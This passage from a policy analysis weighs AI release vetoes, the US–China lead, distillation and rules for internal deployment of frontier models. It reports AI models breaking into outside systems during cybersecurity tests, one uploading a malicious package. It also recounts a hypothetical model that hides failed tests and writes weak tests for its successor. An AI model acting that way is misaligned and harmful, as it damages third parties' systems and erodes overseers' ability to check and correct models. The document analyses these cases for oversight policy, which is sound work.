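| 4 months (Mozilla) | 25% | 37% | 74% |
| 6.5 months (middle of Epoch's range for hacking) | 15% | 23% | 45% |
| 8 months (CAISI, April) | 12% | 18% | 37% |

A 30-day review uses up a quarter of the lead at most, while 90 days could use up most of it.

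Critics of nonproliferation ask how long a veto could keep a dangerous ability from spreading. For hacking, the estimates suggest roughly half a year. That is long enough to repair a lot of software, but afterward anyone may be able to download a model with similar skill. In a test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

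### Whether a US veto could reach a foreign model

UK AISI and CAISI published their hacking tests of Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot was due to post the weights. Neither body had the power to delay the release. An American approval law would not have changed this, since Moonshot is based in Beijing and could post the weights from there.

Congress could still require approval for any model offered to people in the United States, much as the EU applies its rules to foreign companies that serve Europeans. Moonshot would then need permission to sell access to American customers. If it ignored the rule, officials would have to act through American companies that help people get or use the model.

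This has precedents. A 2024 law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, with fines of up to $5,000 per user, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The Commerce Department also banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky in 2024. Older legal powers are less certain to apply. The main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and judges cited that exemption in 2020 when they blocked an earlier attempt to ban TikTok. Model weights that anyone can download for free might also be exempt, so Congress would do better to write a new rule than to rely on sanctions law.

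| Who would have to act | What a law could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| App stores and the developer | Remove the app and block American users | People who disguise their location |
| Sites that host model files | Take down the weights | Foreign sites and copies already downloaded |
| Cloud providers | Stop offering the model as a ready-made service | Customers who rent computers and load their own copy |
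| Businesses that import or build on the model | Keep it out of their products, or out of banks, hospitals and government work | Private individuals and everyone abroad |

Cloud providers could also check customers' files against a list of digital fingerprints, but even slight retraining changes a model's fingerprint. To catch altered copies, they would have to inspect what customers run, which is expensive and raises serious privacy problems.

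Such a ban would mostly affect people who obey the law. It could keep American hospitals from using an unsafe model, which is worthwhile if the model endangers its own users. But it would do little to stop a criminal, especially one abroad, from using the model to attack those hospitals. A veto would therefore restrict American developers of open-weight models far more than their Chinese competitors, and some American businesses would lose a cheap product without becoming much safer from attack.

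Washington has not settled what to do about Chinese AI models. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes one camp that wants to restrict or ban them in American infrastructure and another that warns this would hurt software developers who rely on them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. Fedasiuk would sanction laboratories that obtain American technology by fraud but leave open models alone. His plan punishes companies for how they build models, so it would not help against a dangerous model built honestly.

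### Whether delay wastes the lead or protects it

Suppose American models lead by *G* days, a review takes *R* days, and rivals also lose a share *s* of that time because they learn from American models once these are public. The lead after the review begins is

*G* − (1 − *s*)*R*.

If the American lead is 198 days (6.5 months), a 45-day review would cut it to 153 days against rivals who learn nothing from American releases. The lead would fall to about 175 days if the review also delayed rivals by half as long, and would stay at 198 if it delayed them by the full 45 days. In the table's worst case, a four-month lead and a 90-day review, rivals who learn nothing from American releases would be only 32 days behind.

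The loss happens once and does not grow with each new model, as long as developers keep training the next model while officials review the last. If lost revenue or missing customer feedback slowed research itself, the loss would accumulate. An extra ten days per generation would add up to 100 days after ten generations.

Those who think a delay wastes the lead believe *s* is close to zero. Fedasiuk argues that copying explains less of China's progress than many in Washington think, and that ending it would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. He credits DeepSeek's January 2025 breakthrough mainly to its own work on training methods. Buyers may also switch to a cheap Chinese model that is good enough and never switch back. Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Claude Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in a test of general text.

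The opposite view starts from distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Washington think tank SCSP. One of the four, MiniMax, reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. If copying starts that soon, a 45-day hold would delay it by about 45 days. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these counts, but a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs.

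The Fable 5 recall is a rough test of whether holding back a model delays foreign rivals. Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of copying Fable, but Fable had been public for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out, three in June and 15 in July. Moonshot may have copied quickly near the end of its work, or learned more from earlier Claude models. Either way, the June hold did not keep a strong Chinese rival off the market for long.

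Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes a broader case for patience. He argues that a lead of a few months means little if China can steal or copy it, and that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power. He estimates that a leading US laboratory has around 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which could make its research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, it would make up for a 45-day delay in about 50 days. But if American research were that much faster, the gap should be widening by months every year, whereas the British estimates show it shrinking. Chinese developers are probably gaining a lot from copying and published research, or else Parrack's figure is too high.

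Parrack's proposal also differs from a veto because it would slow research while companies kept deploying AI widely. A review delays deployment without slowing research, so it would hold back some of the use that he thinks makes the extra computing power valuable.

The American lead of months leaves enough time for a review lasting weeks, but not for everything people want from a slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that reducing the risks of superintelligent AI to a very low level would take many years, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. On that view, a domestic veto could catch a dangerous model but could not provide enough time to reduce the risks that far.

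Knowing the size of *s* would do much to settle the dispute. *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that the useful figure is how far behind Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. Today's benchmarks cannot measure this, because a company can get the same high score whether it copied the skill or developed it.

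Researchers could compare skills that American companies release freely with skills they restrict. If Chinese models caught up within weeks on the released skills but took much longer on the restricted ones, copying would be the likely reason. Kimi K3's strength in web design and weakness in hacking fit that pattern, but Moonshot may just have put less effort into hacking. The current crackdown on distillation provides another test. If the gap between American and Chinese models widens after American companies block the accounts used for it, while Chinese computing power stays about the same, holding back a release should also slow rivals. But Washington is also tightening chip controls, so the two effects may be hard to separate.

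The traffic records that could show the losses from the Fable 5 recall would also help settle whether reviews send business to Chinese companies, if the records counted Chinese models separately. If most of the lost traffic went to other American models, the United States would lose little business from a short review, even if Anthropic lost a lot.

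## Models used inside the company before release

An AI developer can use a new model internally as soon as it runs. Its staff may use it for months to write software, run experiments and build the next model, and a reviewer who first sees the model shortly before release can't undo any of that by refusing approval. By contrast, a drug maker cannot treat patients outside a trial until the FDA approves its drug, so the agency decides before the drug has had most of its effects.

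Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether a model's developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". If a law lets officials block only a model's public release, the company's own engineers can keep using the model.

### What can go wrong before release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the British research group Apollo Research, was an early attempt to map the dangers of internal deployment. It was mostly about future systems, and it acknowledged that outsiders knew little about how companies used their own models.

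One danger it describes is loss of control through research. Suppose a model has learned in training to hide failed tests so that it can finish a job, and nobody has noticed. Engineers ask it to write the tests for its successor. If it writes weak ones, the successor may also hide failed tests and still pass. The engineers then use the successor to prepare the model after that, and each generation becomes harder for them to check, even if no customer ever uses any of these models.

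The Apollo report also warns that a company whose models did most of its research could pull far ahead of its rivals and the government without hiring anyone or announcing a product. A few executives would control that advantage, and outsiders might not know it existed. This forecast depends heavily on how far AI can speed up its own development.

Theft is a more familiar risk. Someone who steals an unreleased model's weights gets its abilities before anyone outside the company has prepared for them. The thief can also remove any safeguards the developer has added, so a later refusal to allow release would restrict the developer's customers but not the thief.

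*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that internal use differs from public use in how companies configure the model, what it can access and what it does. For example, engineers may run a version that refuses fewer requests, give it passwords and source code, and let it change the systems that train other models. The paper also notes that internal use doesn't produce the complaints and bad press that often push a company to fix a public product.

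### How much work the models already do

The best-known figure for how long a company used a model internally before release is still GPT-4's six months or more. Developers seldom publish when staff began using a model, so outsiders cannot calculate the usual period for 2026 models. They cannot infer it from the pace of releases either, because a company can have several models in progress at once. A company that launches a model every two months may have used each one internally for six months.

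Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). The company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its top executives, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

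Those statements are hard to reconcile, and both come from a company with products to sell. If the October account is more accurate, a model's first months inside a company matter mainly because of the risk of accidents and theft. If Kavukcuoglu is right, those months also determine how capable the next model will be, and a review that waits until release happens at the wrong stage.

### Break-ins during tests

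The clearest evidence of harm before release comes from testing. On July 23, Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) called OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "unprecedented".

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four similar cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

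Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026). British government testers reported a separate incident involving a Claude model, so moving tests from companies to a public body would not remove the risk.

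These were accidents during the kind of test an approval law would require. If one hacking test in 1,000 had a misconfigured internet connection, an agency that handled 90 applications a year and ordered 20 tests for each would expect almost two accidents a year. Testers could reduce that number by using computers with no physical link to the outside and having a second team check the network before each run. Both precautions take time, and isolated computers cannot be used to test how well a model works online.

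Supporters of earlier control cite the break-ins. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office quotes her complaint that companies set their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". The September coalition letter that ARI (2026) published also cites the break-ins in asking for checks before internal use. But a company would also have to run hacking tests to get permission for internal use, and the same accident could happen during those tests. The break-ins are therefore a better argument for rules on safe testing, and for inspectors who can enforce them, than for another permit.

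### Which rules cover internal use

California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a new frontier model when it deploys the model. The law defines deploying as making a frontier model "available to a third party", and excludes sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation. A company therefore does not have to publish this report for a model that only its own staff use.

SB 53 does regulate internal use in other ways. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law does not define "extensively", and the state cannot order a company to stop using a model internally because of a worrying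 summary.

SB 53's incident rules would also miss much of what happened in the summer of 2026. Loss of control is reportable under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at another company's servers normally injures nobody. The developer might still have to report the break-in if the model had deceived its makers in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have gone further. It defined "deploy" to include "to use a frontier model", with exceptions for development and evaluation, and banned deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought most of the law into line with California's. The California, New York and Illinois laws do not require permission for internal use. AEI's *Regulating the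 Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

Whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside a company is disputed. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law) says the duties for models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others. The same recital adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". Companies that sign the code of practice accept that they should manage risks along "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. A signatory that used a model for a year without selling it would have promised to assess the risks, but the AI Office might struggle to prove a breach of the Act itself.

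The main federal texts differ just as much.

| Rule or proposal | Event that triggers its main check | What it requires for a model used only by staff |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Making the model "available to a third party" | Safety framework; confidential risk summaries every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California's | Safety framework and reports, but no permit |
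| EU AI Act and code of practice | Placing the model on the market | Risk management during development, for companies that signed the code |
| Executive Order 14409 | Release to trusted partners | Nothing; even the review before release is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Making the model available "to a third party" | Risk summaries, continuing assessment by a verifier, and possible emergency orders |
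| MONITOR Act | Release | No approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | "Internal or external deployment" | Testing by government evaluators |

The FRONTIER Act copies most of California's definition of "deploy", but many of its duties don't depend on deployment. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a large developer's framework to cover the decision "whether to internally utilize such model". The developer would have to report to Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months, unless officials agreed in writing to another schedule. For a very large developer, all of the licensed verifier's duties would cover internal use as well as release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan confirms that emergency orders would also cover internal use.

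The MONITOR Act has the strictest rule on release but appears to restrict internal use less. In September, its sponsor, Schiff, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and he wanted a law requiring every developer to have them. But as Hashim and colleagues describe his December bill, it requires approval before release.

### Evaluators and speed limits in the SAFE draft

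Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test a model both before the company's own staff could use it and before release. The evaluators would work inside the company, so they could see how engineers configure a model and which systems it can reach. An outside tester with a login might never learn this.

How strict an approval requirement for internal use would be depends on when internal deployment begins. If it begins when the first engineer uses the model, evaluators would have to approve early and unfinished versions. If it begins when the whole company gets access, a team of 50 could use the model to design its successor before any test. Staffing would also limit the program, since the 43 people CAISI could afford in 2026 would provide eight evaluators for each of five companies.

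Hashim and colleagues call the draft the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development and with AI that improves itself. CAISI could require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", or "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say these powers together would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

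Limiting capability growth targets what people fear, but nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it has been trained. Officials could tell a company to pause when its models' test scores rose by more than an agreed amount in three months. This would require test scores precise enough to measure the change, and CAISI's own two figures for GLM-5.2 on the Chrome test differed by 2.6 percentage points.

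Inputs such as chips and electricity are easier to count, but developers get more out of them every year. Suppose a company may use 10²⁷ operations a year for training, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given result each year. After three years, the same allowance would achieve what 8 × 10²⁷ operations would have achieved at the start. To hold progress steady, CAISI would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would need a good estimate of how fast the methods were improving.

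A rule on human oversight could start from figures like Google DeepMind's 88 percent. CAISI could require a human to contribute to a minimum share of code changes, or to approve every large experiment. But an engineer who approves 400 changes a day isn't meaningfully overseeing them. Inspectors could check how carefully engineers review changes by planting a few obvious errors and counting how many they catch.

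Most of the draft's rules would not begin for 18 months, and this delay would weaken the limits on growth more than the other rules. If companies automate much of their research in that time, CAISI would be trying to slow a process already under way.

### One model from training to release

The timeline below follows a hypothetical model. The company obeys the law, makes one mistake in a test and suffers one theft. It notices each on the day it happens.

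| Date | What happens | Which rule would act |
|---|---|---|
| January 8 | The company starts training the model | Approval before training: the company needs its permit by this date |
| April 2 | Engineers start using the model for their daily work | Approval before internal use |
| May 14 | In a hacking test, a wrong setting lets the model into another firm's network | Inspection: officials could have checked the network first. Reporting: a 72-hour rule makes the report due on May 17 |
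| June 11 | An intruder copies the weights | Reporting: the report is due on June 14 |
| July 2 | Internal use reaches three months | Reporting: the first risk summary is due |
| July 9 | The company starts training a successor with code the model wrote | Approval before training applies again. Inspection: officials can examine the code |
| August 3 | The company applies to release the model | Approval before release: a reviewer sees the model for the first time |
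| September 17 | The 45-day review ends | Officials approve or refuse the release |

Engineers have been using the model for 123 days when the reviewer first sees it. If officials refuse to approve it on September 17, the thief will have had a copy for 98 days and its successor will have been training for 70. Refusal does nothing about the events of May and June, but it still protects the public from misuse by ordinary customers, which may be the larger danger for a model that helps beginners with weapons.

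Approval before internal use might have prevented the theft if officials had made better security a condition. But the May accident might just have happened in March instead, when the company would have been running tests for its application.

### Permission, inspection or reports

Governments already require permission for some dangerous work that never leaves a laboratory. An American university needs a license to run a small research reactor, and a laboratory must register with the government before it keeps anthrax, whether or not it sells anything. A similar rule for AI could follow the procedure for drug trials. The company would file its plan and could start using the model internally after 30 days unless officials objected.

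Such a rule would be hard to enforce because outsiders can see a reactor but can't see whether a company's engineers have started using a model. Officials would depend on access logs, whistleblowers and inspectors. The rule would also miss some early risks, because developers often train a model by letting it act in practice environments, and it could escape from one of those before anyone had used it for work.

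Reviewing internal versions could slow research considerably. If each of 30 models a year had ten internal versions and each version needed a 45-day review, officials would have about 37 reviews under way at a time, compared with 3.7 for the released models alone. Delays would also accumulate, since engineers use one model to build the next. If six generations in a row were each delayed 30 days, the company would fall 180 days behind, nearly all of the 198-day American lead used in the earlier calculation. That is an upper limit, because engineers could work with the previous model while they waited. Officials could reduce the workload and the delays by reviewing only versions that scored well above the last one they approved.

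A permit for large training runs would be easier to enforce, because data center operators and utilities could notice such a run. Large runs are few, and a company can apply while it prepares its data. But officials would have to decide before the model existed. They could check the company's security and its forecasts, as *Certified Safe* proposes, but could not test the model's abilities. Companies would also have a reason to keep their runs just below the size that requires a permit.

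Continuous inspection depends less on choosing the right moment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, keeps resident inspectors at the plants and rotates them so that they don't become too close to the operators. Inspectors at AI companies could read logs, attend safety meetings and check test networks without making engineers wait. They would find some problems within hours. But every inspector with access to unreleased models is another person a spy could recruit, and inspectors who couldn't stop anything themselves would have to persuade someone who could. An emergency order that covers internal use, as in the FRONTIER and SAFE texts, would fill that gap.

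Reporting is the least burdensome option because engineers can keep working. Officials learn about accidents within days if the company recognizes what has happened and reports it honestly. Reports work less well for slower dangers, since a quarterly summary may arrive after the company has moved on to another model. A reporting law would also penalize concealment without giving officials an independent way to discover it.

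### The incentive to keep a strong model private

A rule that applies only to release could lead a company not to release a model. Suppose selling the model would earn $1 billion in profit, but copying by rivals would cost the company $700 million. The company would gain $300 million by releasing it. If a review cuts the profit from sales to $500 million and the loss from copying stays the same, the company would lose $200 million by releasing it. It would then do better to keep the model for its own research, which needs no approval.

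If the delay also halves the loss from copying, to $350 million, release still pays. The incentive depends on whether a review holds back copying as much as it holds back sales, which is also disputed in the argument about China.

Most developers need revenue to pay for their data centers, so few could afford to hide every strong model. They would be most tempted to hide a model that was unusually good at AI research, because it would be very valuable inside the company and selling it would help rivals. A company could also sell what the model produced, such as a new drug or a software audit, without giving outsiders access to the model. The public would get some of the benefit, but independent researchers could not examine the model.

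Companies have reasons to withhold models even without a veto, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A strict rule on release with no rule on internal use would give them another reason. Testing before internal use, as in the SAFE draft, removes this incentive because the company faces the same check whether or not it releases the model. A training permit also removes it, since the company has to apply before it decides whether to sell the model. Inspection and reporting rules leave the incentive to withhold models roughly unchanged if they cover private and public models equally.

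### Evidence that would settle the choice

The most useful record would show when serious incidents happen. California's incident reports must already state whether an incident involved internal use, and the state is due to publish anonymous totals each year from January 2027. Because the law leaves out most losses of control that hurt nobody, the totals may be too small to show a pattern. California could also ask companies to report near misses. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's decisions about how to carry out SB 53, which would include this one, to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

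If most serious incidents happened during training and testing, Congress should prioritize inspectors and rules for safe testing over a longer review at release. If most happened after release, extra controls on internal use would be hard to justify.

Researchers also need to know how much a new model speeds up its maker's work. A company could measure this by giving the model to a random half of its research teams a month before the rest, then comparing what the two groups achieved. A small difference would suggest that internal use adds little to the pace of development. A large difference would strengthen the case for control, but it would also show that waiting for approval slows research substantially, which would favor inspection over permits.

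A separate trial could test inspection. A few companies could plant harmless violations, such as an AI agent with access it should not have, or a test network with an open connection to a dummy server. Resident inspectors would look for the violations at some companies, and outside auditors or officials reading quarterly summaries would look for them at others. If the inspectors found 18 of 20 within a day and the officials found three within a quarter, reporting alone would be too weak. If the auditors did nearly as well as the inspectors, the government could avoid paying for an office in every laboratory.
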